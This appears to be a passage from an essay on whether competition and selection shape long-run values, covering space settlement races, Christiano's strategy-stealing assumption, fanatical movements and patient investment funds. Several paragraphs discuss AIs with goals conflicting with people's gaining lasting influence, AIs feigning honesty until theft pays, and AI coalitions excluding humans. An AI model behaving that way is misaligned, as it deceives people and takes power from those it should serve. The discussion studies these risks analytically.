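Ten years later, Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, described a much livelier interior. He now assumed that even a moderately developed oasis could defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need. If a few colonists stay behind when the seeds leave, they can develop their oasis, resettle the abandoned ones nearby and hold them all indefinitely. Leaving them there puts the frontier colonists at only a slight disadvantage, so selection against it is weak.

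The frontier selects strongly for speed, but those who stayed behind end up with most of the resources, which weakens the link between winning the race and owning the universe. Hanson says the habits of those who stayed behind could be "somewhat arbitrary". They would all descend from frontier colonists but need not share the colonists' hurry. He gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

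He also expected colonists who have fallen somewhat behind to become risk-loving about speed. They would give up a moderate speed for a chance at a much higher one, because only that could return them to the frontier. The investor with 20% of the wealth had a similar reason to bet differently from her richer rival.

### Whether scruples slow expansion

Hanson's colonists spread from one source, but selection might also act between civilisations that arise separately. Some writers on the long-term future have generalised his argument into the Grabby Values Selection Thesis. According to the thesis, some values lead their holders to take more territory, so those values should be more common among the civilisations that control the most resources.

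Selection has more opportunity to act within a civilisation than between civilisations, because many factions can compete over many generations. This internal selection ends if one government or one AI system fixes the civilisation's values early on. Selection between civilisations can continue after that, but each civilisation may expand only once, so the outcome depends on how early each one starts and how fast it travels.

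The thesis is hard to deny in this general form, but its importance depends on how much particular values speed up or slow down expansion. The most worrying suggestion is that concern about bad outcomes slows it. Two factions might both want to fill the stars with happy people. The first also cares about suffering and expects careless expansion to cause one unit of it for every ten units of happiness, so it has a reason to spend time and resources on precautions and to give up some opportunities. The second counts only the happiness, so it has no such reason to slow down.

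The cautious faction cannot simply settle the stars first and deal with suffering later, because expansion itself would cause some of the harm. Expansion might start wars with other settlers, and the software that runs the probes might be able to suffer. An error in copying the cautious faction's values might produce the outcome it most wanted to avoid, and such an error would be far worse for it than for the careless faction. Its members could try joining the careless faction to moderate it, but the more they slowed expansion down, the more reason the careless faction would have to push them out.

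Nobody has measured this effect, and it could be small for several reasons. If engines are good enough, even half-hearted expanders will travel at close to the speed of light, and enthusiasts can't go much faster. Selection within a civilisation also needs many competing factions and a long time, and so far few people are competing over space. Another objection is that long expansion depends on solving new problems, which societies do best when they tolerate criticism and correct their mistakes. Such societies may also make moral progress, in which case the fastest expanders would be less callous than the thesis suggests. An agent that cared only about preventing suffering might also destroy resources instead of settling them, and settling quickly would not protect against that.

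### Agents that gain nothing from a truce

Agents with locust-like values want to grow and consume as fast as possible, and have no other use for what they take. They would burn a newly reached galaxy if that got them to the next one 1% faster. An agent that wants paper clips would lose a great deal by doing this, because it could have turned the galaxy into paper clips.

Two paper-clip makers might still burn galaxies if each feared that the other would get ahead. But both would prefer a slower race, so they have a reason to negotiate. The locusts would gain nothing from a truce, since burning resources is what they want to do anyway. The same problem arises with weapons. Ordinary rivals can agree to keep small arsenals and use the resources they save for other things, but an agent that values power for its own sake has nothing else it wants to use them for.

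It isn't obvious where such agents would come from, as few people would deliberately create one. They could emerge gradually if agents that at first wanted growth as a means came to want it as an end, since those that did would never pause to use up what they had gained. They would also need to be capable enough to build ships, deal with unfamiliar problems and compete successfully with intelligent rivals. Burning a galaxy gives them an advantage only if it adds a useful amount of speed.

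### How much a small advantage is worth

If two groups start with equal resources and one grows at 5% a year while the other grows at 4.5%, the first will have about 150 times as much as the second after 1,000 years. Hanson's *The Great Filter* similarly argues that colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate will be outnumbered.

But no settlement could grow at 5% for that long by adding territory. Starting from one star system, it would need the resources of about 5 × 10^21 systems after 1,000 years. By then it could have spread no further than 1,000 light-years. There are only about 17 million star systems within that distance, assuming the density of 0.004 per cubic light-year used in *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018), a study of the physics of rapid settlement.

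A speed limit makes territory grow with the cube of time instead of exponentially. If one civilisation's sphere expands at 99% of the speed of light and another's at 98%, the ratio of their volumes is

(0.99/0.98)³ = 1.03.

The faster civilisation has 3% more territory after 1,000 years, and it still has 3% more after a billion.

That 3% also takes a lot of resources. A probe must carry fuel to brake at its destination, and the launch must accelerate that fuel as well as the payload. By Sandberg's formulas, even with perfectly efficient engines, a launch at 98% of the speed of light uses 50 times the mass of the payload, and one at 99% uses 100 times.

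Even so, Sandberg concludes that the fuel for a very fast expansion would be a tiny share of the resources within reach. The solar system could supply enough to launch probes at 87% of the speed of light. A region only 464 times as wide could supply enough to launch them so fast that radiation left over from the Big Bang became a serious obstacle. Beyond some speed, dust and radiation destroy the probe, so burning more resources achieves nothing. He allows two exceptions. A very dangerous route might require huge numbers of spare probes, and two rivals who had both reached the maximum speed might launch as many probes as possible to improve their chances of winning.

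Sandberg's disagreement with Hanson's earlier paper is mostly about how far each probe travels. Hanson's seeds make short hops, so selection can act over many generations to favour slightly faster seeds even if they waste slightly more. Sandberg considers probes that fly straight to distant galaxies, which leaves few generations. If such long flights are possible, locust-like agents have little to gain by burning the resources they find.

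The 3% figure also assumes that the two spheres never meet. If two groups start near each other and each keeps whatever it reaches first, the faster one eventually surrounds the slower one. The table shows the territory left to the slower group if they start at the same moment, 10 light-years apart, in a universe that isn't expanding.

| How much slower the second group is | Radius of its final territory |
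|---|---|
| 1% | 500 light-years |
| One part in a million | 5 million light-years |
| One part in a billion | 5 billion light-years |
| One part in a trillion | 5 trillion light-years |

The last figure is out of reach in the real universe because space is expanding. By Sandberg's figures, even a probe moving at the speed of light could never get to places now more than about 15 billion light-years away. A group slower by one part in a trillion would reach that limit long before its rival surrounded it, and would end up with nearly half of everything within reach. A group 1% slower would get a small patch of one galaxy. The outcome for neighbours therefore depends almost entirely on whether their values slow their probes at all. Their values might make no difference to speed if satiable or scrupulous agents can copy the fastest methods, as they can under the strategy-stealing assumption.

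### Starting first

A pursuer with no better engines can't catch a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that the first group to start settling space could get away before anyone else could intercept it, and favours international agreements made well in advance.

A head start is less decisive while engines are still improving. A ship that leaves d years later but flies faster arrives first if

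L/v₁ > d + L/v₂,

where L is the distance and v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the earlier and later ships. Over a billion light-years, Sandberg calculates, it is worth waiting a year to gain one billionth of the speed of light. Rivals who understand this might all wait until technology stops improving. The group with the most resources then wins, because it can send the same probes to the same places slightly faster. The poorer group has a reason to launch early and in secret.

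A group that gathers resources first can also arrive before one that sets off at once. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources leaves immediately for a destination 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. Its rival can reach only 55% of the speed of light and would take about 360 years. If the rival first settles nearby stars and then puts their resources into one fast launch, it can arrive in 214 years. It wins only if it spends between seven and 40 years gathering resources. The first group loses because it left immediately, though it could have gathered resources first too.

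Delay matters much less between civilisations that begin far apart. If two expand at the same speed but one first spends an extra century thinking about what it wants, its territory is only 0.03% smaller a million years after the other set off. When a civilisation arises could matter far more. Leaving aside the expansion of the universe, one that starts a billion years after another has about half as much territory when the first has been expanding for five billion years. A civilisation that started at the same time as its rival would fall that far behind if it travelled at 80% of its rival's speed. A hesitant civilisation that evolved early could therefore end up with more territory than an eager one that evolved late.

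### Defending territory and expanding for safety

If settled territory is easy to defend, a satiable agent that stops expanding loses share only until the empty territory runs out. After that, the insatiable agent cannot expand further, and the shares stay constant. If territory is easy to conquer, the satiable agent may eventually lose everything to a rival that gets larger every year.

Distance helps the defender. *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains that invading ships must carry fuel to brake on arrival, because they can't count on help at the destination. This makes them much less efficient than projectiles, which don't need to slow down. But the light from a projectile's launch gives the defender some warning. A projectile fired from the Andromeda galaxy at 90% of the speed of light would arrive more than 250,000 years after that light, and a small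 push early on would make it miss. A laser beam fired from the same distance gives no warning, but it has to be aimed using light that is 2.5 million years old and then takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It could hit a planet on a predictable orbit, but not a habitat that keeps changing course.

Sandberg adds that defenders could destroy their own resources before an invader captured them. An invader that wanted those resources would then lose whatever it had spent on the attack.

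*Colder Wars* takes the opposite view, that deterrence won't work in space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost certain. The two positions are partly about different things, because an attacker might be able to destroy a settlement without being able to take it over. Hanson allowed for this when he wrote that long-distance weapons might be cheap. Destroying a rival gains the attacker no resources directly, but it removes a competitor, and a young civilisation on one or two planets would be an easy target. The argument for defence is strongest for mature civilisations that have already spread out and whose neighbours are millions of light-years away, and it applies much less to rival factions in one solar system.

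The threat of attack also gives satiable agents a reason to expand. An agent who wants only one comfortable planet may want it to stay comfortable for a billion years, and could settle the surrounding stars to keep rivals away or to store backup copies of everything she values. Such expansion need not consume many resources. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* describes civilisations that spread widely while using small fractions of what is available locally and leaving living worlds alone. If these civilisations can keep others out, they control the territory whether or not they use it.

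How far satiable agents would expand depends on the balance between attack and defence. If defence takes few resources, a satiable agent needs only a modest buffer, so it can stop expanding early and live safely with a shrinking share. If attackers have the advantage, its safety depends on its strength relative to its rivals', so it has to keep expanding for as long as they do, behaving like an insatiable agent even though its values are satiable.

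## Copying the winning strategy: whether values matter once agents plan ahead

Selection can't favour insatiable values over satiable ones if agents with either kind expand equally hard. If every agent could work out which behaviour wins and adopt it for its own reasons, competition might stop affecting which values survive.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2013 that something close to this would happen. *Should we expect the future to be good?* (Crawford, 2024) breaks his argument into three premises and disputes them all: that the people who care most about the far future will have the most influence over it, that their values are mostly acceptable, and that a future shaped by people with such values will be good.

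### Why selection might favour only patience

Christiano observes that nearly any aim for the far future gives an agent the same early goals, such as surviving, gathering resources and holding off rivals. Suppose a woman wants to fill the universe with happy people and a man wants to fill it with copies of himself. If she starts making people happy at once while he spreads unopposed, she will soon have only a negligible share of the universe left to fill. So she spreads as fast as he does, or agrees on limits with him, and makes people happy later.

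Animals don't reason backwards from a distant goal, so they don't behave like this. They act on drives such as hunger and fear, and evolution can make them spread only by giving them drives that lead them to do so. Christiano sees a similar problem in organisations. Those that value growth for its own sake expand readily, while others find it hard to pursue growth as a means without compromising their aims.

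Living things also pass on their values badly. Parents can't choose what their children will care about, and a foundation that grows by hiring gradually takes on the values of the people it can hire. Christiano expected machine intelligence to let agents plan far ahead and choose their successors' values.

Selection would then not depend on what agents ultimately want, but it would still favour patience, as it does among savers. Besides saving more, people who care about the next century may have more children to influence it, or use their political power to shape lasting institutions instead of winning this year's disputes. Christiano concluded that wishes about one's own near future would eventually have little influence.

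This would not necessarily favour altruism. Wishes about next year would lose influence, whether for one's own comfort or for relieving poverty, while a wish to live for ever in a private galaxy would keep its influence. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) likewise objects that patient values may be selfish or serve a misguided ideology. Christiano's optimism therefore depends on a separate guess about what people want in the long run. He expected that, if people reflected and bargained successfully, a future shaped by everyone's long-term wishes would be perhaps ten times worse by his standards than one shaped by his values alone, but probably not a thousand times worse.

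### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano (2019) later made the claim about neutrality more precise in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, which considers AIs whose goals conflict with people's. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much "flexible influence", meaning power they can use for whatever they turn out to want. The people may also have AIs working for them.

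The name comes from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, the second player cannot have a method that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the method herself, because an extra mark never hurts in this game.

*Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* proves a version of the assumption for games in which players divide a fixed total and the rules treat everyone alike. Suppose 90 of 100 players belong to one coalition and the other ten to another. The large coalition can split into nine groups of ten, each independently using the same randomized strategy as the small coalition. All ten groups then have the same expected share, so the large coalition can expect 90% of the total.

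Small coalitions have no such guarantee. In one game, everybody names a number, and those who named the most popular one share the prize. A majority can secretly agree on a random number and take nearly everything. A reader of the article pointed out that in some games even a coalition of almost two thirds can't get more than half.

The proof also requires the large coalition to know how its rivals choose their moves and to be able to make the same moves. But in real competition, the best way to gain resources depends on where an agent is and what it already has. The article leaves open how to adapt a rival's strategy to different circumstances.

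Copying the winning strategy may be easy in space settlement. A self-replicating probe must already carry an enormous amount of information about engineering and navigation. Adding instructions to create happy lives once the race is over might increase that information by a billionth and slow the probe by a trillionth, too little for its owners to lose much territory. The plan requires the probes to compete as hard as any others for billions of years before acting on those instructions. Computers can compare spare copies of their instructions and correct errors, so the probes' aims might last much longer than an animal lineage's.

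People who care less about the long term than their rivals still start at a disadvantage. Christiano suggests counting only the part of their preferences that concerns the long term. If people put a tenth of their resources towards it and an equally rich AI puts in everything, they get one eleventh instead of half. He thinks an AI might gain such an advantage once, but that strategy-stealing would work as usual from then on. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the idea, replied in the comments that if people would care far more about the long term after reflection, even one such loss could deprive them of much of the universe's potential value.

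Dai also doubted that people could copy a strategy too complex for them to understand, since an AI assistant that respected its users' mistakes would do worse than an AI that pursued its own goals. Christiano answered that users could leave the details to the assistant. They could ask it to acquire influence on their behalf and keep them in control of that influence, and it could use everything it knew about which resources would be useful. This works only if people can build assistants that reliably do what they ask. Christiano also worried that people might hand over their resources to an AI with other goals because doing so seemed wise at the time.

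### When an agent can't afford to copy

A person who refuses to lie or steal can't copy a rival who wins by lying and stealing. Someone willing to do these things for a good enough cause may still find that the winning method defeats that cause, as when rapid expansion would cause the suffering they want to prevent. Liberal democracies have competed well for about a century, which suggests that decent methods need not be a handicap, but only a few of the political systems that people or machines might try have existed in that time.

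Some values also require their holders to protect something fragile. People who want biological humans to survive must supply them with air and food and shield them from attack, while a paper-clip maker can abandon any place that becomes hard to defend. The paper-clip maker can also threaten the humans, but it has nothing comparable for its rivals to threaten.

Keeping values stable across successors also takes resources. An agent that doesn't care what its successors want can skip the checks and grow faster, but this does little to promote its own values, because the successors may end up with different ones. An agent that doesn't stop to reflect can have a similar advantage. It may launch its probes while others are still deciding what they want, even if it would have regretted the decision after more thought.

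The assumption can also fail when groups compete by persuasion. A movement with an easily spread message may recruit people its rivals can't reach, and the rivals can't adopt that message without giving up their own values.

How much these problems matter depends on who the competitors are. Selfish agents, too, may have scruples or something fragile to protect. A reputation for keeping promises can attract partners who would avoid a known liar. Some possible values, such as a desire to grow for growth's sake, will nearly always give an advantage over one's own, but they affect the outcome only if somebody holds them and has enough resources to use the advantage.

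### Races that both sides would rather stop

Copying can also succeed and still leave everyone worse off. Suppose two agents each own half of a galaxy and compete for a second one, which they will divide in proportion to what each spends on the race. If one spends c and the other spends d, the first ends up with

(0.5 − c) + c/(c + d)

galaxies. Each agent keeps raising its spending until a little more would cost as much as it gained. When both do this, each spends 0.25 and finishes with 0.75 of a galaxy. If they had agreed to split the second galaxy without a race, each would have had a whole one.

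Neither agent has an advantage in this example. Both lose by racing, so both have a reason to make an agreement, though each would need a way to check that the other was keeping it.

If the agents want different things, an agreement can prevent the waste and still leave one of them at a disadvantage. Suppose the second agent cares only about its share of the new galaxy, so it spends its entire 0.5 on the race. The first agent's best response is to spend about 0.21, which leaves it with 29% of the new galaxy and a total of 0.59 of a galaxy. If it instead offered its rival 75% of the new galaxy to call off the race, it would have a total of 0.75. The rival would accept, and would get three times as much of the new territory as the first agent because it had less to lose by racing.

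An agent that fears disaster more than defeat has a similar problem. Suppose groups A and B both want to control a new technology. A values winning at 3, a victory for B at 2 and a disaster that ruins them both at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first and can try to seize the technology, wait or concede. An attempt to seize it succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise causes the disaster. If A waits, B has the same three options, and if both wait, each has an even chance of winning.

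B would try to seize the technology, because a 60% chance of 3 is worth 1.8 and an even chance is worth only 1.5. A can foresee this, so waiting is worth just 1.2 to A, a 60% chance of B winning, which A values at 2. Trying to seize the technology is worth 1.8 to A and conceding is worth 2, so A concedes immediately. Nobody takes any risk and nothing is wasted, but A loses because it would rather see B win than risk the disaster. The theorem about coalitions doesn't cover this game, because the two groups are not dividing a fixed total.

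### Patient fanatics

Crawford accepts for the sake of argument that patient people will have the most influence, and asks who they would be. He calls those who roughly share Christiano's values "aligned longtermists". But religious fundamentalists, Nazis and Maoists have also cared intensely about the long-run future.

He models the competition with the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory,

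dx/dt = x(f − f̄),

where x is a group's share of the population, f is the rate at which the group spreads and f̄ is the average rate for everyone. A group can spread through its children or by converting other people. Suppose aligned longtermists start at 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5 a year, while everybody else cares mainly about the short term and has a rate of 1. The aligned longtermists then make up 10% of the population after about five years and 60% after ten. At a rate of 1.1, it would take them about 50 years to reach 60%. (Crawford's paper has them reaching 5% within seven years at this lower rate, but the equation gives about 17.)

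In another version, 0.2% of the population are fanatics who spread at a rate of 1.8. The aligned longtermists grow to just over 20% in about eight years and then decline. After 20 years they are back to about 1%, and nearly all the rest of the population are fanatics.

Crawford thinks it implausible that any fanatical movement would spread faster than everyone else forever. He also gives an example in which ten movements take turns spreading at a rate of 2 and otherwise spread at 0.8. Aligned longtermists start with 5% of the population and spread steadily at 1.5. In every period some movement spreads faster than the longtermists, but by the model's equation the longtermists make up more than 90% of the population after ten periods, because each movement's rate averages only 0.92.

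The result therefore depends on how fast each group spreads over the long run, which the model takes as an input and can't predict. Impartial concern for everyone may appeal to people in peaceful and prosperous times, but Crawford points out that fanatical movements have grown fastest when people were frightened and wanted a strong group to belong to. Aligned longtermists may currently be closer to the forefront of technology, but others could catch up, and fanatics would hesitate less to use that technology in extreme ways.

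People who reason well and compromise may have more influence per head, but so may a small group willing to seize power by force. This is consistent with the claim that selection favours patience, since fanatics are patient too, but it casts doubt on the claim that selection is neutral about what patient people want. A religion and a charity can use the same methods to mine an asteroid, but their beliefs affect how many followers they attract.

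Crawford also doubts that patient people will have more influence than impatient ones. Aligned longtermists are reluctant to do anything drastic and irreversible because they think about how much is at stake, how little they know about the consequences of their actions, and whether their own values would survive reflection. Someone who cares only about the next few years can still do things with very long-lasting effects. Crawford's example is Donald Trump's withdrawal of the United States from the Paris climate agreement.

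This is a good objection to the idea that caring about the future is enough to control it. It applies less to the slower effects of saving, because a cautious person can leave a fortune invested and decide later how to use it. The objection and the effects of saving can both hold if cautious savers gain wealth steadily but lose most of their influence in a few sudden events.

Crawford argues that even complete control might not lead to a good future. Aligned longtermists could fail to give powerful AIs the values they intended, or succeed and later find they no longer endorse those values. They could also come into conflict with aliens. He concludes that nobody has a principled way to assign a precise probability to a good future.

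### Where human values came from

In his argument for optimism, Christiano takes agents' final aims as given. Another argument is that competition creates values and has already created many that people admire.

Plankton live in fairly uniform water and compete for the same sunlight, but no single species has replaced the rest. Energy that an organism uses for one ability isn't available for another, so organisms specialise. When one species becomes very common, others gain by exploiting or resisting it, which limits its advantage. Human ancestors also faced harsh competition, and groups that cooperated did better than individuals who fought alone. Affection helped people cooperate, and anger at cheats discouraged cheating. Societies then turned these drives into ideals such as honesty, justice and duty. By this reasoning, many competing AIs might develop similar values.

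Cooperation is advantageous only under certain conditions. The competitors must have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them, and they must be able to gain from working together. They also need to communicate, and to meet often enough to remember who cheated. Finally, thinking has to take time and effort. A rule like "don't steal" saves a person from working out every time whether a theft would benefit them. An agent that could do this calculation instantly might behave honestly for centuries without valuing honesty, and then steal once theft benefited it.

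AIs might cooperate much better than people and still fail to meet these conditions. If they could read each other's code, they could prevent cheating without trust or a sense of justice. An AI that wanted paper clips and one that wanted staples might even merge into a single agent that wanted both, weighted by their bargaining power. Large empires have often been hard to hold together because generals rebel and officials keep the taxes, but a ruler who could send out exact copies of herself would have much less of this trouble. In the extreme, one group could grow until no coalition could restrain it.

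Evolution produced kindness at least once, so competition doesn't always destroy it. But human cooperation developed mostly among individuals of similar strength, and people have treated weaker species far less kindly than they have treated each other. A society of AIs could have friendship, trust and law among its members without extending any of these to humans. If its members cooperated only because they benefited from it, many people would not call that friendship.

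### Disagreements about facts and about values

Many of these disputes are about facts, even if nobody can settle them yet. They include how much speed a probe gains by burning more resources, how well an agent can preserve its values in its successors, and whether people in a crisis will keep turning to fanatical movements. Another is whether every mind that can model itself is conscious. If every such mind is, even a future of ruthless competition would contain a great deal of conscious experience.

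Whether that future would be good depends partly on one's values. Two people could agree about everything that would happen in it and still judge it differently. Someone who values knowledge, growth and variety for their own sake might welcome it, while someone who cares mainly about suffering might think it worse than an empty universe.

Christiano's guess that other people's long-term wishes would turn out reasonably well by his standards involves both kinds of question. Forethought doubts that reflection would bring people's values together. Small initial differences in values could grow with long reflection, just as two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are far apart after a hundred miles. Even two people who both want as much happiness as possible could disagree about which experiences are happiest and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently,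 so each might see little value in the other's ideal future. Agreement is more likely if there are moral truths that any careful thinker would discover. But Forethought warns that such truths might seem alien to most people, who could learn them without being moved to act on them.

Greater wealth may not make people much more altruistic either, even though a rich person soon runs out of comforts to buy but can always help more people. By Forethought's figures, billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of what they would earn at a 5% return. Future technology may also give rich people new ways to spend money on themselves, such as making thousands of blissful copies of their own minds.

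Groups that never agree might still both get nearly everything they want by trading. In Forethought's example, a majority with ordinary moral views turns the Milky Way into its idea of a utopia, while a minority that wants as much total happiness as possible takes all the other galaxies. This works because one galaxy is almost enough for the majority. Two groups that both wanted as many galaxies as possible, for different purposes, would gain much less from such a trade.

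## How fast selection works and what stops it

In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson asks why funds that reinvest nearly everything they earn don't already own much of the world, as they should if patience wins in the long run. Investment returns have long been well above economic growth, so a fund that spent little would have grown faster than the economy. Individuals die and cannot control what others do with their money afterwards, but religions, nations and firms can last much longer. Such groups could use high returns to buy influence over the distant future cheaply, yet few of them save for it.

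### The missing patient funds

A fund gains on the economy only if its return exceeds its spending rate plus the economy's growth rate. Suppose investments earn 7% a year after inflation and the economy grows by 3%. A fund that spends nothing doubles relative to the economy about every 17 years. A fund that spends 5% a year grows by only 2% and falls behind, so an American foundation that pays out the legal minimum of 5%, or a university that spends 5% of its endowment, spends too much to count as patient.

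Few donors have tried spending nothing. *The magic of compound interest?* (2011) discusses a gift in trust that would earn compound interest until 2936. The New York Times reported in 1961 that the interest "could ultimately shatter the nation's financial structure". According to the post, the trust could become enormous and still be small relative to the economy, because returns may not exceed growth over so long a period. If returns exceeded growth by one percentage point, the trust would grow about 17,000-fold relative to the economy between 1961 and 2936. *giving now vs later* predicts that interest rates will fall in the very long run, which would narrow the gap between returns and growth.

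*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* points out that donors who want money ready for an emergency can invest it themselves, so they may see no need for a special fund. But a donor's own reserve passes to someone else when the donor dies.

The law used to limit how long private trusts could last. Under the rule against perpetuities, which developed in England between 1680 and 1833, everyone's claim to the property had to become certain within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the trust began. That kept most family trusts to about a century. Cronan (2023), in *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus*, reports that many American states have abolished the rule. Kades (2023) warns that the resulting trusts can keep wealth in a family indefinitely, and that American courts also let trusts protect their beneficiaries' income from creditors. Most of the repeals followed a change in federal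 tax law in 1986, so these trusts have had little time to grow relative to other fortunes.

Elsewhere, legal permission to last forever has not been enough to make funds survive and grow. Founders in the Islamic world set up probably tens of thousands of perpetual charities, called waqfs, but very few have survived or seen their endowments grow. If 99% of organisations disappear within a century, as one rough estimate has it, and lose their money when they do, the effect is equivalent to losing 4.6% a year. If 1,000 funds each grew four percentage points a year faster than the economy until they disappeared, the ten left after a century would each be 55 times larger relative to the economy. Together, though, they would hold only about half the share of the economy that the original thousand held.

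Hanson considers three explanations for the puzzle. The first is that genes still control culture, so the evolved discount of about a half per generation still sets the interest rate. A reader objected that ageing alone explains most impatience, because people have little reason to save for when they are old.

The second explanation is that people are so bad at long-term planning that cultures learned not to trust them with large reserves. Hanson notes that projects costing over $1 billion take up 8% of world output, tend to run late and over budget, and usually cost more than they are worth. Cultures have instead invested in converts, children, prestige and war, whose gains are harder to steal or mismanage. He leans towards the third explanation, that cultures are still learning. They have found ways to pursue long-term aims in a few areas, such as religious conversion, but no general way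 to make long-term plans or hold assets.

The record of large projects is weak evidence about saving, because an organisation that can't build a dam on budget may still be able to hold shares. Harvard Magazine's *The short-term investing trap* (2019) describes a more relevant problem. Investors want funds that rank in the top quarter, so managers chase that ranking regardless of long-term growth. The economists Josh Lerner and Victoria Ivashina suggest giving pension-fund managers a share of an investment's profits, or letting them invest alongside the fund.

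If cultures are still learning, patient funds may still appear. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson predicts that our descendants will one day take much longer views than we do.

### How long selection takes

A firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals can be fairly sure of lasting another year, Hanson writes in the same post, but it is less likely to stay profitable for decades. The time selection needs is roughly one divided by the difference in growth rates. If one fortune grows faster than another by d a year, the ratio between them rises by a factor of about 2.7 in 1/d years. For the faster one to go from 1% of their combined wealth to 99% takes

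2 ln(99)/d, or about 9.2/d years.

With an advantage of one percentage point, that is 920 years. With a tenth of a point, it is 9,200.

Luck can hide the advantage for much of that time. If the difference between two investors' returns has a volatility of σ a year, it takes about (1.645σ/d)² years for the better investor to have a 95% chance of having gained on the other. With a volatility of 10% and an advantage d of one percentage point a year, this is about 270 years, and halving the advantage quadruples the time.

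LeBaron (2007), in *Wealth Evolution and Distorted Financial Forecasts*, simulated investors with a γ of 0.5, 1 and 2, using weekly returns similar to those of real shares. The investor with log utility (γ = 1) pulled clearly ahead only after 30 to 40 years on average, and after 500 years her share of wealth still varied widely between runs. In further simulations, investors also had to forecast returns. When they didn't have log utility, wealth moved towards those whose forecasts were far from the best available.

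Selection against mistaken beliefs can be just as slow. Yan concludes from calibrated versions of his model that it is "excessively slow". His survival index implies that if two investors differ only in their forecasts of growth, and one is right, the other's relative consumption falls each year by about

(error ÷ volatility of output)²/(2γ).

The table shows how long it typically takes to halve when volatility is 2%.

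| Error in forecast growth | Halving time with γ = 1 | Halving time with γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 550 years | 1,660 years |
| 0.2 percentage points | 140 years | 420 years |
| 0.4 percentage points | 35 years | 100 years |
| 0.8 percentage points | 9 years | 26 years |

The mistakes that last longest are also the hardest to notice. Even with a century of data, an estimate of average growth would have a standard error of 0.2 points.

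Investors who trade many assets have more chances to be wrong. *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy* (Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden, 2013) finds that an investor who misjudges expected returns by 20% loses almost 95% of her wealth in about 25 years, or about 12% a year. Losses from separate mistakes add up, so an investor would do equally badly if she made errors about 24 unrelated assets and each error cost her 0.5% of her wealth a year.

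In *Loss Aversion, Survival and Asset Prices*, Easley and Yang study an investor who dislikes losses on stocks more than he enjoys gains. Loss aversion makes him more cautious than his rival, who is already more cautious than an investor with log utility, so his share of wealth eventually shrinks toward zero. In their calibrations, he still has, on average, more than half of his initial wealth share after 100 years. He stops affecting stock prices much sooner, because he chooses not to hold stocks. But if his patience parameter is 2% higher than his rival's, he can take over the market.

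Investors with accurate beliefs may also be slow to exploit other people's mistakes. In *Equilibrium Portfolio Strategies in the Presence of Sentiment Risk and Excess Volatility*, Dumas, Kurshev and Uppal (2007) model traders who overreact to news. These traders' mood swings make shares riskier, so investors who interpret the news correctly hold fewer shares than they otherwise would, unless they are very optimistic about growth. Dumas and colleagues conclude that the extra volatility may last a long time.

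### Threats and seizure

While patient agents slowly accumulate resources, others can try to take them. *Evolution of Impatience* (Levine, Modica and colleagues, 2015) shows that the threat of punishment can favour impatient people even if nobody carries it out.

The model has farmers, who plant wheat, and sheriffs, who demand some of it. A sheriff sees how patient a farmer is, uses some of his own wheat to prepare a punishment, and tells the farmer how much wheat he wants. The farmer plants, harvests and decides whether to hand it over. If he refuses, he suffers the punishment one period later. The types that spread are those that end up with the most wheat, regardless of when they get it.

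In one example that fits the model, everyone starts with one bushel. A perfectly patient farmer (β = 1) plants a quarter of a bushel and harvests half a bushel. A farmer with a β of 0.5 plants a sixteenth and harvests a quarter. If no sheriff comes, the patient farmer ends up with 1.25 bushels and the less patient one with 1.19.

A sheriff provides protection worth one bushel to either farmer, but he can demand 1.13 bushels from the patient one and only 0.28 from the impatient one. The impatient farmer cares half as much about a later punishment, and the sheriff, knowing this, also prepares one only half as severe. Impatience is therefore an advantage if a farmer has more than about a 7% chance of meeting a sheriff.

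As farmers become less patient, sheriffs earn less and become rarer, which makes patience more worthwhile again. If farmers can have any level of patience, this example settles with sheriffs making up about 9% of people and farmers having a β of about 0.72. The sheriffs evolve to be perfectly patient, because preparing punishments is an investment. Society would have more wheat if the farmers were patient and the sheriffs were not.

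Impatience protects farmers only if sheriffs can recognise it. Otherwise sheriffs would demand the same from every farmer, and the patient farmers would win. Levine and colleagues mention a related effect in a model of the oil cartel OPEC, in which less patient members keep to the agreement only if they receive a larger share of the profits.

Outright seizure works differently, because the risk of losing everything need not depend on how patient the owner is. A 1% yearly chance of total loss reduces the growth of patient funds as a group by one percentage point. If impatient owners face the same chance, the difference in growth between the two groups doesn't change. Patient funds lose ground only if their size or age makes them more attractive targets.

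### Taxes

A flat tax on investment income slows everyone's accumulation without stopping selection. If the tax rate is τ and wages are negligible, the wealth of a household with log utility grows at

(1 − τ)r − ρ.

The gap between two households' rates of wealth growth equals the gap between their discount rates. A progressive tax can close the growth gap. If one household's discount rate is one percentage point lower than another's, its wealth stops growing faster than the other's once its wealth tax rate is one percentage point higher.

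Taxes can also make the fortunes of equally patient families grow at different rates. A family that pays 40% of its fortune in tax every 30 years, when the older generation dies, loses 1.7% a year. Cronan says that perpetual trusts can avoid tax indefinitely, so the fortune of a family that used one would grow 1.7 points faster, a bigger advantage than being one point more patient.

### Institutions that outlive their purpose

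William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, in 1379, partly so that its members would pray for his soul. The college has lasted for more than six centuries, but its fellows no longer pray for him. Hundreds of other medieval benefactors paid for prayers that have also stopped.

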